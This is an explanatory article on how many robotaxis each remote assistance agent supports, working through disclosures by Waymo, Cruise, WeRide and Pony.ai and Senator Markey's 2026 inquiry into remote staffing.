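# Remote assistance staffing for robotaxi fleets: how many vehicles each human supports, and what happens when many need help at once

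## How remote assistance works and what a staffing ratio measures

A robotaxi carries passengers with no driver on board. Its automated driving system, the hardware and software that monitor the road, steer, brake and accelerate, does all of the driving. Companies that run robotaxis employ people in remote centres to give a vehicle information or advice when its software cannot resolve a scene. This help is called remote assistance, and the people who give it are called agents, though Zoox uses the term "tacticians" and Tesla uses "operators".

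One agent can support many vehicles, because each vehicle needs help only now and then. The staffing ratio is strictly the number of agents on duty divided by the number of vehicles, so it falls as each agent takes on more vehicles. Most people find the inverse, vehicles per agent, easier to read. The ratio affects the cost of a ride through agents' wages. It also determines how many agents are available when a vehicle fails in an odd way or a blackout stops hundreds of vehicles at once. Companies can count both agents and vehicles in several ways, and the ratio means little without some idea of what an agent does.

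### One request from start to finish

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven American developers of automated vehicles. The most detailed reply was a letter of 17 February from Ryan McNamara (2026), head of operations at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

A vehicle sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous scene. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an earlier explainer, gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern, where the driving system sends a person a request to identify which lane the cones close. According to McNamara, the system also sends requests when it could confidently proceed but would benefit from more context.

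Software then assigns the request to a free agent certified for that kind of task. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation developed. The agent may only need to confirm a lane closure, or may instruct the car to prefer a certain lane. In the hardest cases, the agent draws a suggested path for the car.

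McNamara put the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds", which includes the agent's reading and typing. Transmission takes little of that time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Meanwhile, the driving system keeps driving or holding the car still, and continues to evaluate the road. When the advice arrives, the system checks it against the current scene and either follows it or rejects it. In one Waymo video, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. After sending advice, the agent returns to what McNamara called the "work assignment pool" and takes the next request, which can come from any vehicle.

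McNamara wrote that the driving system resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers, perhaps because the truck that blocked the lane has moved. This makes a raw count of requests a poor guide to workload. A request that lapses before anyone opens it takes no agent time, while one that lapses as the agent is studying the video takes nearly as much as a completed one. McNamara did not separate the two. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, states that all seven companies refused to disclose how often agents help their vehicles.

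This account comes largely from Waymo, though the company had the auditing firm TÜV SÜD examine the programme in 2025, including whether its agents' work met the industry's definition of assistance. The assurance about bad advice is the weakest part. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore unsafe guidance, but his office cited federal crash investigators' finding that a Waymo vehicle passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent. The software does check agents' advice, as the cyclist example shows, but it misses some errors, so the quality of an agent's answer matters as well as its speed.

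Agents also specialize. Waymo reserves collisions, contact with police and towing for an Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States and are its most experienced agents. Other agents handle lighter tasks, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car or whether the seats are clean. A company may therefore have many free agents but none available for a crash.

### Assistance, driving and monitoring

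The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, published by SAE International, a professional body of engineers. It defines remote assistance as the "event-driven" provision of information or advice by a person elsewhere to help a driverless vehicle continue its trip when its system meets a situation it cannot manage. The automated system still performs the whole driving task while it receives help. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. An agent sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed.

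Remote driving differs from remote assistance. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving task in real time by steering, braking or accelerating, and has the authority to overrule the automated system. SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently, sometimes for remote driving alone and sometimes for both remote driving and remote assistance.

In everyday speech, continuous monitoring falls between remote assistance and remote driving, which causes a good deal of confusion. SAE distinguishes monitoring from being receptive to an alert: a person who hears a telephone ring was not necessarily monitoring the telephone. Similarly, a Waymo agent in the pool can respond to a request without having monitored the car. Someone who watches a moving car on a screen, ready to stop it, has a different job, which the British standards body BSI (2023) classes as remote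 driving if the watcher is there to make immediate, safety-critical interventions. Company language can blur this distinction. Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, told Markey that the company's remote team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet" and, in the next sentence, that its members are not in the loop until a vehicle sends a request.

A remote driver can drive only one car at a time, so a company that depended on remote driving for ordinary trips would need about as many drivers as moving cars. A person who monitors several cars must divide attention among them for the whole shift, even when nothing happens. Only event-driven assistance allows a pool of agents to serve a fleet many times its size, because a car takes up no one's time until it sends a request.

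The boundary has exceptions. Tesla allows remote driving at low speed as a last resort, and Waymo has built a tool that lets an Event Response Team agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles. McNamara wrote that nobody had used it outside training. International terminology is unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for United Nations vehicle rules that treats "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" as the same thing and describes the whole area as still developing.

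The argument behind the definitions is about whether assistance is a safety function at all. The AVSC (2023), an industry consortium under SAE, describes it as guidance without direct control, useful when circumstances exceed what the driving system can handle. Philip Koopman, a researcher in automated-vehicle safety, concluded from this in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that assistance keeps vehicles available for service, so frequent calls might be a problem for economies of scale but not for safety. He saw the danger in a confused vehicle that keeps driving without requesting help. French transport officials at the DGITM (2024) add a condition that seems right, which is that if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, the developer must include that intervention in the safety case. Whether a fleet relies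 on its agents for safety depends largely on what its cars do while a request goes unanswered.

### The minimal risk condition, and why a safe stop can block a road

In most designs, a robotaxi stops when its trip cannot or should not continue. SAE calls this end state a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Robotaxis are Level 4 on SAE's automation scale, which means that the system drives within set limits of place and weather and must be able to reach this condition without a human.

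Several companies design their remote assistance so that a vehicle can stay safe without an answer from a remote agent. A Motional vehicle that meets strange traffic controls at a pick-up point comes to a safe stop, sends a proposed plan and waits for an agent to approve it or suggest another. If no remote answer solves the problem, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition. Samuel Wempe of Motional wrote that the company may then send field staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck remain safe if an agent never responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if the connection fails.

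SAE's definition covers crash risk but not the effect on people stuck behind the car. It also allows the vehicle to stop in its current path of travel. A robotaxi stopped with its hazard lights on in the only open lane of a narrow street can therefore meet the definition.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to fix this by splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given every constraint, including faults in its own driving system. The *expected* condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, assuming the driving system has no faults. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the car can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, the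 attainable condition is stopping in the lane, but the expected condition is still stopping on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed. According to the proposal, Level 4 becomes circular without a fixed expectation, because whatever stop a system manages counts as success. The driving system is hard to separate from the rest of the car, however, and it is not obvious which of the two includes a brake actuator.

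A car that pauses for an agent's answer may not be in a minimal risk condition, because its trip has not ended and its system is still driving, at zero speed. Either way, how long it holds up the drivers behind it depends on how soon an agent is free. Futurism described footage of a Waymo car that froze and blocked a street, so that an ambulance had to reverse out and find another route. A Waymo spokesperson said the company prioritizes moving out of the lane autonomously "when appropriate and able". When that fails, someone has to move the car by hand. Waymo has roadside staff who do this, but whoever is nearest may do it instead. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a case in which a police officer got into the front seat after about 30 seconds and then needed nearly a minute, in contact with Waymo, to disengage the system and drive the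 car into a parking garage.

### Which vehicles and which people

Suppose a company has 1,000 registered robotaxis. On a given day, 600 are active and the rest are under repair, in reserve or being tested with a human at the wheel. At 3 p.m., 300 of the active vehicles are driving on public roads and the other 300 are charging or waiting. The company employs 50 agents, 10 of whom are on duty, and its whole operations staff, including mechanics and cleaners, numbers 600. Every line of the following table describes this company at that moment.

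| Vehicles counted | People counted | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 registered | 10 agents on duty | 100 |
| 600 active that day | 10 agents on duty | 60 |
| 300 driving at that hour | 10 agents on duty | 30 |
| 1,000 registered | 50 agents employed | 20 |
| 1,000 registered | 600 operations staff | 1.7 |

Which line to use depends on the question. Vehicles driving per agent on duty is the best measure of agents' workload, because cars in a depot send few requests, but it also varies the most over a day. Payroll cost depends on the number of agents employed. A company that wants to look efficient has an incentive to prefer the first line. Outsiders often use registered vehicles, probably because those figures are easy to find in permits and press statements.

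The last line is relevant to questions about jobs and total labour cost. SAE lists remote assistance as one of the fleet operations functions for a driverless service, alongside checking that vehicles are ready, dispatching them, authorising trips, handling breakdowns and customers, dealing with police, and repairing the cars. SAE keeps dispatch separate from assistance even when the same person does both, so companies with dual-role staff have to decide how to count them, and may decide differently.

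In *Advice, not control*, Waymo gives the size of its fleet and the number of agents on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team. McNamara's letter gives the same two counts but withholds operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential business information. This isn't really a contradiction, because dividing one count by the other gives only an average over every city and hour. That average doesn't show how many cars were on the road in one city on a Saturday night, or how many of the agents on duty held the certificate that a particular request required.

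### From seats to employees

Companies employ more agents than they have on duty at any one time, mostly because each agent works only part of the week. Keeping one seat staffed for all 168 hours of the week takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for illness, holidays, training and lunch breaks.

The replies to Markey supply some of the missing terms. Tesla's agents typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift in the seat, not counting a half-hour lunch and two 15-minute breaks. At five shifts a week, each agent covers 37.5 hours, so staffing one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes about 4.5 employees. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis from Michigan, requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and its agents have 6 hours and 55 minutes of active time per shift. Five of those shifts come to about 34.6 hours, so the company would need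 4.9 employees per seat if it staffed the seat around the clock (the shifts it listed cover only the day). Assuming a modest five weeks a year for holidays, illness and retraining, the two figures rise to about 5.0 and 5.4. Five employees per seat is a fair rule of thumb, and the 50 employees and ten seats in the table are based on it.

Longer shifts change the schedule more than the number of staff needed. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour day and night shifts in which agents alternate between four days on and three off, and three on and four off. Agents average 42 hours a week, so four crews cover exactly the 168 hours in a week. That leaves no one to fill in during breaks, when Aurora's agents must leave their workstations.

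Waymo's typical shifts run from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. They overlap by an hour at each change, so a headcount at 1:30 p.m. would include two crews. Some agents on duty may also be unavailable, because a tired agent can log out for a break, and the software stops assigning them requests until they reconnect.

Few companies would staff the same number of seats at every hour. A company can calculate how many employees it needs by adding up the seat-hours it plans for a week and dividing by the hours an average employee actually spends in the seat that week.

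### What moves the ratio

How many vehicles an agent can support depends first on how often the vehicles request help. If the rate per vehicle halves and nothing else changes, the same agents can support about twice as many vehicles. McNamara wrote that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to set staffing, and that better software has "materially reduced" the rate per mile, though he gave no numbers. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by March 2026, after its software became better at changing lanes and steering around things. This shows how quickly the work can change, but not whether the total number of requests fell. The rate also depends on the developer's threshold for requesting help. Waymo's practice of sending requests even when the car could proceed gives the car a second opinion but adds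 to agents' workload. A rival with a stricter threshold would look more efficient even if its software were no better.

The time an agent spends on each request matters as much as the number of requests. Confirming a lane closure might take ten seconds, while dealing with police, a passenger and a tow truck after a collision could take half an hour. On those illustrative figures, one collision uses as much agent time as 180 lane closures. Staffing models start from the offered load, which is requests per hour multiplied by agent time per request.

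The staffing ratio also depends on how much idle time management allows. Some agents must be waiting at any moment if cars are to get answers within seconds. A company can raise its vehicles per agent by improving its software or by having agents wait less, and on an ordinary day the published number may look the same either way. Nalevanko wrote that Zoox monitors its agents' utilisation, the share of their time on duty spent handling requests, across its centres in real time. When utilisation climbs too high, the company can bring in more agents, transfer sessions to another centre, or cut the number of robotaxis available to riders.

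## What Cruise and Waymo have disclosed

Cruise and Waymo have each published enough numbers for an outsider to estimate how busy their agents are. Cruise, which General Motors owned, released its numbers in November 2023 in response to a newspaper story, a month after a serious crash led California to suspend its permits. Waymo released its numbers in February 2026 in response to a senator.

### Cruise in November 2023

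The New York Times reported on 3 November 2023 that half of Cruise's 400 cars were in San Francisco when the company halted its driverless service, and that 1.5 workers supported each vehicle. Two people familiar with the operation told the newspaper that workers had intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles.

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied in a comment on Hacker News. In a passage reprinted in Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, he wrote that agents assisted the cars 2–4% of the time on average, and that cutting this further would save little money. He added that Cruise had deliberately overstaffed its remote centre to handle local bursts of requests, and that the 1.5 workers included people doing other jobs. Cruise then told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every 4 to 5 miles, and that it had one agent for every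 15 to 20 driverless vehicles.

Shifts and other jobs can explain why the Times's figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle is 22 to 30 times Cruise's figure of one agent per 15 to 20 vehicles. At Cruise's ratio, the 200 San Francisco cars needed 10 to 13 agents on duty. If Cruise staffed those positions around the clock, with about five employees per position, it employed 50 to 67 agents. The Times's ratio implies 300 workers for the same cars. Agents would then have made up about a fifth of the staff, and the rest would have cleaned, charged, repaired and retrieved cars.

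That fits Vogt's objection, though Cruise never published the breakdown needed to check it. It also makes his remark about cost easier to believe, because on these numbers Cruise would still have had more than one worker per car if it had eliminated remote assistance altogether.

Cruise and the Times disagreed less about frequency than the headlines suggested, since Cruise's 4 to 5 miles lies at the favourable end of the newspaper's range. They disagreed mainly about what happened in a session. The Times described what SAE calls remote driving, writing that workers frequently had to do something to control a car remotely after a signal that it was having problems. Tiffany Testo, a Cruise spokesperson, described what SAE calls remote assistance. She said that the cars often opened a session before it was clear that they needed help, for example when construction blocked the intended path,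 and that the agent supplied "wayfinding intel" without controlling the car.

Cruise's figures also give a rough average session length if we assume a speed for the cars. At 10 miles per hour, which is plausible for dense city traffic with stops, a car takes 24 to 30 minutes to cover 4 to 5 miles. If remote assistance takes up 2% to 4% of that time, the average session lasts about 30 to 70 seconds. At 15 miles per hour, it lasts about 20 to 50 seconds. Either average would be consistent with many quick confirmations and a few long problems.

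An agent's utilisation is the share of time each car needs help multiplied by the number of cars per agent. If each car needs help 2% of the time and each agent has 15 cars, the agent is busy 30% of the time. At 4% and 20 cars, the agent is busy 80% of the time, and at the midpoints of the two ranges, 3% and 17.5 cars, just over half the time.

An agent who is busy 30% of the time has 42 free minutes in each hour, so one will nearly always be available when a car requests help. An agent who is busy 80% of the time has only 12. If ten agents covering 200 San Francisco cars had been that busy, an average of eight would have been occupied at any moment, leaving two for a burst of requests. That is hard to reconcile with Vogt's claim that Cruise deliberately overstaffed. If he was right, Cruise was probably operating in the lower half of the range.

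The published numbers are averages, so they don't show whether enough agents were free when many cars needed help at once. Several cars may send requests within a minute when a concert ends or a fire engine closes a street. It is also unclear what Cruise counted as time in session. If a car opened a session early and then solved the problem itself, the session may not have occupied an agent, and true utilisation would have been lower than the published figures suggest. If agents had to write up notes between sessions, that work would have raised it.

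Cruise had already stopped carrying passengers when it disclosed its ratio of 15 to 20 vehicles per remote assistant, and it never learned how that ratio would change with a larger fleet. Independent investigators examined the company's conduct after the crash, and Dan Luu has put a copy of their report online. They called the suspension of Cruise's permits a "self-inflicted wound" and faulted the company for treating a video of the accident as all the information that regulators needed. Fortune (2024) reported in October that General Motors still expected Cruise to return to driverless commercial service but had set no date. Cruise had lost $435 million in the three months to September, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

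### Waymo's 70 agents

Waymo kept such numbers confidential until February 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. On 4 February, the day after sending his letters, Markey questioned Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, at a Senate hearing. Peña revealed that some agents worked in the Philippines. He declined to say how many agents the company had, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*.

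In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) accused the industry of putting off accountability for these workers in the belief that it would soon stop needing them. He calls them remote drivers, which SAE's definitions do not support, but his main point does not depend on that term. He argues that the safety of the car and its remote assistant should be assessed together, and nobody can do that with information about the car alone.

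Waymo disclosed its staffing figures on 17 February, in a blog post and in McNamara's letter to Markey. It had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. About half of the agents were in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest were in Arizona and Michigan.

Dividing 3,000 by 70 gives roughly 43 vehicles per agent. McNamara withheld the company's own ratios, so Waymo has neither published nor endorsed this figure. Futurism's "one human agent per 41 or so vehicles" is a division error. The news article *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* originally made the more serious error of stating that Waymo employed 70 agents in total. According to its correction, 70 is the number on duty, and the company did not disclose how many it employs. At five employees per seat, 70 seats would take about 350 people, or one for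 every eight or nine vehicles.

The figure of 43 also counts cars that are charging, waiting or under repair. McNamara's mileage can be used to estimate how many are driving. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour, averaged over day and night. If the cars average 15 miles per hour including stops, about 1,590 are driving at an average moment, or 23 per agent. At 20 miles per hour, the estimate falls to about 1,190 cars, or 17 per agent. The number of driving cars per agent must be higher on a busy evening unless Waymo puts more agents on duty then. Since the company adjusts staffing by time of day, 70 may well be a typical or average number of agents rather than a constant one.

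Not all 70 agents can do every job. Only the Event Response Team, which is based in the U.S., takes calls about crashes. If half of the agents on duty are in the U.S., at most 35 could belong to that team, or one for every 86 vehicles. The actual number of vehicles per qualified agent is presumably higher, because some U.S. agents may not be on the team.

The even split between countries may not hold at every hour either. McNamara wrote that "approximately half of our RA agents" were in the United States, and Markey's office took this to mean half of the whole workforce. At 3 a.m. in Phoenix it is 6 p.m. in Manila, so Waymo would have an obvious reason to rely more on its Philippine centres during the American night. Waymo has not disclosed whether it does. Night staffing matters if there is a collision at 3 a.m., when the Event Response Team could have its fewest people on duty.

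McNamara said that work moves automatically to another centre if one fails, and that Waymo can deploy additional agents when needed. He did not say how many people were on call beyond the 70 agents already at work, or how long they would take to log in.

### What 70 agents could do in a week

Seventy seats staffed for all 168 hours of the week provide 11,760 agent-hours. McNamara said the fleet covers more than 4 million miles and 400,000 trips a week. That works out to 106 seconds of agent time per trip, or about 10.6 seconds per mile.

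Those figures are upper limits on the help agents could have given, however often cars requested it. At 15 miles per hour a mile takes four minutes, so agents could have been attending to a moving car for at most 4.4% of its driving time, even if they were never idle. At 20 miles per hour the limit is 5.9%. Futurism noted that the earlier lack of detail had let theories spread online that Waymo's cars were not autonomous at all. If the headcount of 70 is right, the agents could not have been driving over a thousand cars. Both the headcount and the mileage come from Waymo, and McNamara did not say whether the 70 included staff who only answer riders' questions.

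Estimating the number of requests from agent-hours is much harder, because it requires assuming how busy agents were and how long each request took. If agents were busy half the time and each request took 30 seconds, which is within the range that Cruise's figures imply, each agent would complete 60 requests an hour. In that hour, the fleet covered 340 miles for every agent on duty, so there would be one request every 5.7 miles.

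Other assumptions are just as defensible. The table shows the average distance between requests for several combinations of them, each assuming 70 agents and 4 million miles.

| Agent time per request | Agents busy 50% of the time | Agents busy 20% of the time | Agents busy 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.9 miles | 4.7 miles | 9.4 miles |
| 30 seconds | 5.7 miles | 14 miles | 28 miles |
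| 2 minutes | 23 miles | 57 miles | 113 miles |

The largest value is 60 times the smallest. The figure of 5.7 miles is close to Cruise's 4 to 5 because of the assumptions behind it, so it does not show that the two companies' cars needed help about equally often. An outside observer could not distinguish a Waymo pool whose agents were busy a tenth of the time from one whose agents were busy half the time, though the first pool's cars would be sending a fifth as many requests.

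These distances are based only on requests that an agent works on, and exclude the majority, which the cars resolve first. If that majority is 80% and takes no agent time, one request worked on every 5.7 miles is equivalent to one sent every 1.1 miles, so Waymo could quote the first figure and a critic the second for the same week.

Waymo does not appear to have updated its agent count since February, though the company has grown considerably. McNamara mentioned six cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported 15 cities in August, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas with commercial driverless service on 1 September. Herger noted that Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet sizes.

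If the fleet had grown to 4,000 vehicles, for example, with the same 70 agents on duty, there would be 57 vehicles per agent. Waymo would need about 93 agents on duty to keep the ratio at 43. If Herger's headline figure of four million monthly trips is right, the weekly total has more than doubled since February, and 70 agents would have only about 46 seconds for each trip.

McNamara expected requests to grow more slowly than miles, and staffing to grow with requests. That is plausible on streets where the cars already drive. The Star's account of the expansion suggests requests could grow faster than that, because it describes cars that keep encountering new situations they have no script for. A fleet that doubles by adding cars in Phoenix may need fewer extra agents than one that doubles by entering seven new cities.

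### What the seven companies withheld

These calculations lack a figure for how often agents intervene. In one of the 14 questions in his letters, Senator Edward J. Markey asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and the proportion in which a person's input changed the car's plan. His office found that every company refused to disclose the frequency. He also asked for internal policies, such as operator-to-vehicle ratios, but no company gave a ratio in its letter.

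The companies gave different reasons, or none:

- Waymo argued that the data would give rivals "deep insights" into its engineering progress and plans for growth. McNamara also wrote that the raw number of requests was "not material" to understanding how well the system performs.
- May Mobility's Nicole DuPuis wrote that the rate changes continually as the software improves, and that companies have no standard way to measure it, so the numbers could mislead.
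- Nuro, which develops driving systems for other manufacturers' vehicles, cited security vulnerabilities and privacy as well as proprietary information.
- Aurora said only that the frequency "varies", and classed the details of its operation as sensitive.
- Tesla left the question out of its numbered answers and wrote at the end that some inquiries would reveal trade secrets.
- Motional described how the mix of its requests had changed but gave no rate, and Zoox gave neither a rate nor a reason for omitting it.

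DuPuis has the best argument, because each developer sets its own threshold for requesting help. Publishing raw counts could even reward a developer for making its cars slower to request it.

Cruise had already published a better measure, the share of driving time during which an agent is working on a car. This share does not depend on how a company counts requests, and multiplying it by the number of cars driving gives the offered load. It wouldn't show how difficult the problems were, but anyone could compare it across companies once they agreed on when to start counting an agent's time.

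Waymo's two arguments are harder to reconcile. If the number of requests is a poor indicator of performance, it is hard to see how it would give competitors deep insights into engineering progress. Perhaps a rival with its own data could interpret a number that would mislead the public. But Waymo has already given rivals a fair idea of what it spends on assistance by publishing its number of agents on duty, fleet size and weekly mileage.

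Complaints about secrecy predate Markey's inquiry. After the Cruise story in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?* that almost no driverless-car company had disclosed how it used remote operators. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems and a former safety adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told him that remote operators could be "the dark secret of ALL self-driving".

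Marcus allowed that Cruise might be fussy and that many interventions might be minor. He wanted to know how the cars would do without help, which can't be judged from the frequency of interventions alone. Help that comes every 500 miles and keeps a car from driving into a flooded road matters more than help that comes every five miles and saves a 20-second wait for a truck to move. The second half of Markey's question, about how often human input changes the plan, came closer to what Marcus wanted to know, but the companies withheld that too.

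The companies disclosed more about transmission delay. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500, and Nuro reported 200. Motional's signals took 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the agent and 80 to return. Zoox gave a worst case of 333 milliseconds, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office considered the variation a safety concern and cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledged in the same report that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

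A delay of a few hundred milliseconds seems minor when the agent needs several seconds to study the scene. The wait for a free agent could be far longer. Markey had asked for the average and worst-case time from a car's request until a human begins to interact with it. McNamara gave only his average for the whole exchange, without a worst case or a separate figure for the wait. The longest waits on an evening when many cars need help at once would be more useful than any of the published delays for judging whether 70 agents are enough.

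Concern about the remote workforce is somewhat bipartisan. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reported that Republican Representative Buddy Carter has also raised it. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, to investigate the industry's practices, and he is also working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

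An investigation by the regulator might obtain more information than a senator's letters, because the companies' stated objection is mostly to public disclosure and a regulator can collect figures in confidence. McNamara objected to putting the data in a letter that might be published without legal protection, Aurora offered a confidential briefing, and Tesla said it was willing to discuss other channels. An investigation would also partly address a complaint quoted in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, that nobody independent continuously checks whether Waymo's practice matches its claims. The 2025 TÜV SÜD audit was independent, but it was a single examination.

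### Why 15 to 20 and 43 do not make a trend

The Cruise and Waymo figures suggest that each agent supported more than twice as many vehicles in 2026 as in 2023. Forecasters of robotaxi costs may be tempted to extrapolate from these two figures.

Cruise and Waymo probably counted vehicles differently. Testo spoke of one agent for every 15 to 20 "driverless AVs", which most naturally means cars operating without a driver at the time. Waymo's 3,000 is its whole fleet. The estimate for Waymo was 17 to 23 cars per agent, depending on speed, when only cars that are driving are counted. If Cruise also counted only those cars, most of the apparent improvement disappears. If it included parked cars, the improvement is real, but its statement doesn't make clear which it counted.

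The two companies may also have counted different kinds of staff. Waymo's 70 people include the Event Response Team, who deal with tow trucks and police officers, and may include agents who check whether a seat is clean. Cruise's ratio covered "RA advisors", and the company did not say who handled its collisions.

Fleet size also complicates the comparison. Vogt said that Cruise kept extra agents to handle local bursts of requests. A small fleet needs proportionately more spare staff for this, because a few stuck cars add a lot to its normal workload. Waymo's fleet was about seven times the size of Cruise's, so it could have had more vehicles per agent even with identical software.

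The work per mile doesn't show a clear difference between the companies either. Cruise's 2–4% comes to between 5 and 14 seconds of session time per mile, at speeds of 10 to 15 miles per hour. Waymo's agents had at most 10.6 seconds available per mile, and worked half of that if they were busy half the time. Waymo's cars may have needed much less help than Cruise's, or about the same amount. The driving conditions also differed. Vogt's percentage referred to complex urban environments, while Waymo's mileage covers six cities, and a mile on a wide suburban road should produce fewer requests than one in central San Francisco.

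Establishing a trend requires two comparable counts from the same company. In February 2026 Waymo was using about 2,940 agent-hours per million miles. If it published its current number of agents on duty and its current mileage, anyone could check whether that figure had fallen, which would mean that each agent was covering more miles. Telling whether better software or busier agents caused the change would also require the share of time on duty that agents spend helping vehicles.

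## What Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators have disclosed

WeRide and Pony.ai, two Chinese companies listed in New York and Hong Kong, have each given investors staffing ratios for more than one date, which Cruise and Waymo never did. WeRide reports going from 10 vehicles per agent to 40, and Pony.ai from 3 to 20. Their executives cite these ratios on earnings calls as evidence that costs are falling. Neither company has explained exactly what it counts. Tesla and Zoox publish no ratio, but Tesla has disclosed more than the others about when its remote staff may drive a car.

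### WeRide in China and abroad

On 23 March 2026 Tony Han, WeRide's chief executive, told investors that the company's "remote assistance human-to-vehicle ratio" had improved from 1:10 in 2024 to 1:40 (*Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He was describing the Chinese business, and said the change made labour cost "marginal". Jennifer Li, the chief financial officer, said the ratio was 1:40 at the end of 2025. She partly credited GENESIS, a simulator that generates rare traffic situations for training, because cars that handle more of these situations need less remote help.

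Li repeated the figure in May but gave a different starting point. In WeRide's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), she called it the "remote safety officer ratio" and said it had previously been 1:10 to 1:20, so the improvement could be anywhere from twofold to fourfold. She added that the ratio outside China was "not 1:40 yet".

On a call in late 2025, WeRide (2025) gave 1:10, or one agent for every ten cars, as a medium-term goal for Abu Dhabi, where it had just started charging for rides in cars with no staff on board. An agent there must therefore have covered fewer than ten cars, at about the time when an agent in China covered 40. A new service needs someone on duty at every hour even though its fleet is small, and its regulator may want closer supervision. These seem likelier explanations for the gap than driving software that was four times worse in Abu Dhabi.

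The ratio in Saudi Arabia is reportedly lower still, at three cars per operator. Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine, took this figure second-hand from the newsletter AV Market Strategist. Public rides in Riyadh began in October 2025, according to WeRide's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In May 2026 Han said that, outside the United States and China, people could hail a fully driverless robotaxi only in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The Riyadh cars probably still had an employee on board, so the ratio would describe a supervised trial.

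These differences affect the company's overall ratio. In May WeRide had about 1,000 robotaxis in China and 300 elsewhere. At 40 vehicles per agent, the Chinese fleet would need 25 agents on duty. If each agent abroad supported ten vehicles, which is WeRide's goal for Abu Dhabi, the other 300 would need 30 agents. That would make 55 agents for 1,300 vehicles, or about 24 vehicles per agent. The overall ratio could fall even if the ratio in every country rose, because the fleet is growing quickly in places with low ratios. WeRide (2026) reported about 400 robotaxis in the Middle East alone at the end of July.

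WeRide and Waymo have similar numbers of cars per agent, but WeRide's cars appear to drive much less. WeRide's figure is 40, and dividing Waymo's fleet by its agents on duty gives 43. Elektroniktidningen put the two companies on the same level, while noting that they drive in different places. Han said that each car in China averaged 15 trips a day of about 5 kilometres, so 40 cars carry passengers for about 3,000 kilometres (1,900 miles) a day. Waymo's mileage in February works out to about 8,200 miles a day for each agent's seat. WeRide's figure leaves out driving without passengers, but even doubled it would be less than half of Waymo's. If requests depend mainly on distance driven, a WeRide agent could have less work than a Waymo agent with the same number of cars.

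That may be changing, since WeRide's trips per car rose from about 15 a day to more than 17 in the first quarter of 2026 and more than 21 in the second. If the ratio stayed at 40 cars per remote assistance seat, the trips each seat covered rose from about 600 a day to more than 840. An agent's workload could therefore grow by 40% without any change in the published ratio.

### Pony.ai's 20 and its target of 30

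In Pony.ai's *First Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), chief executive James Peng gave a ratio of "up to 20", meaning that one remote assistant "can effectively monitor 20 vehicles". Chief technology officer Tiancheng Lou said on the same call that current technology "allows us to achieve" 1:20, compared with 1:3 a year earlier.

Both men were describing how many cars an assistant could handle, so their statements would be true even if Pony.ai had one assistant on duty for every ten cars that day. A design capacity is useful for forecasting costs, but the actual average number of cars per assistant could be well below it, especially at a company that was hiring ahead of a large expansion.

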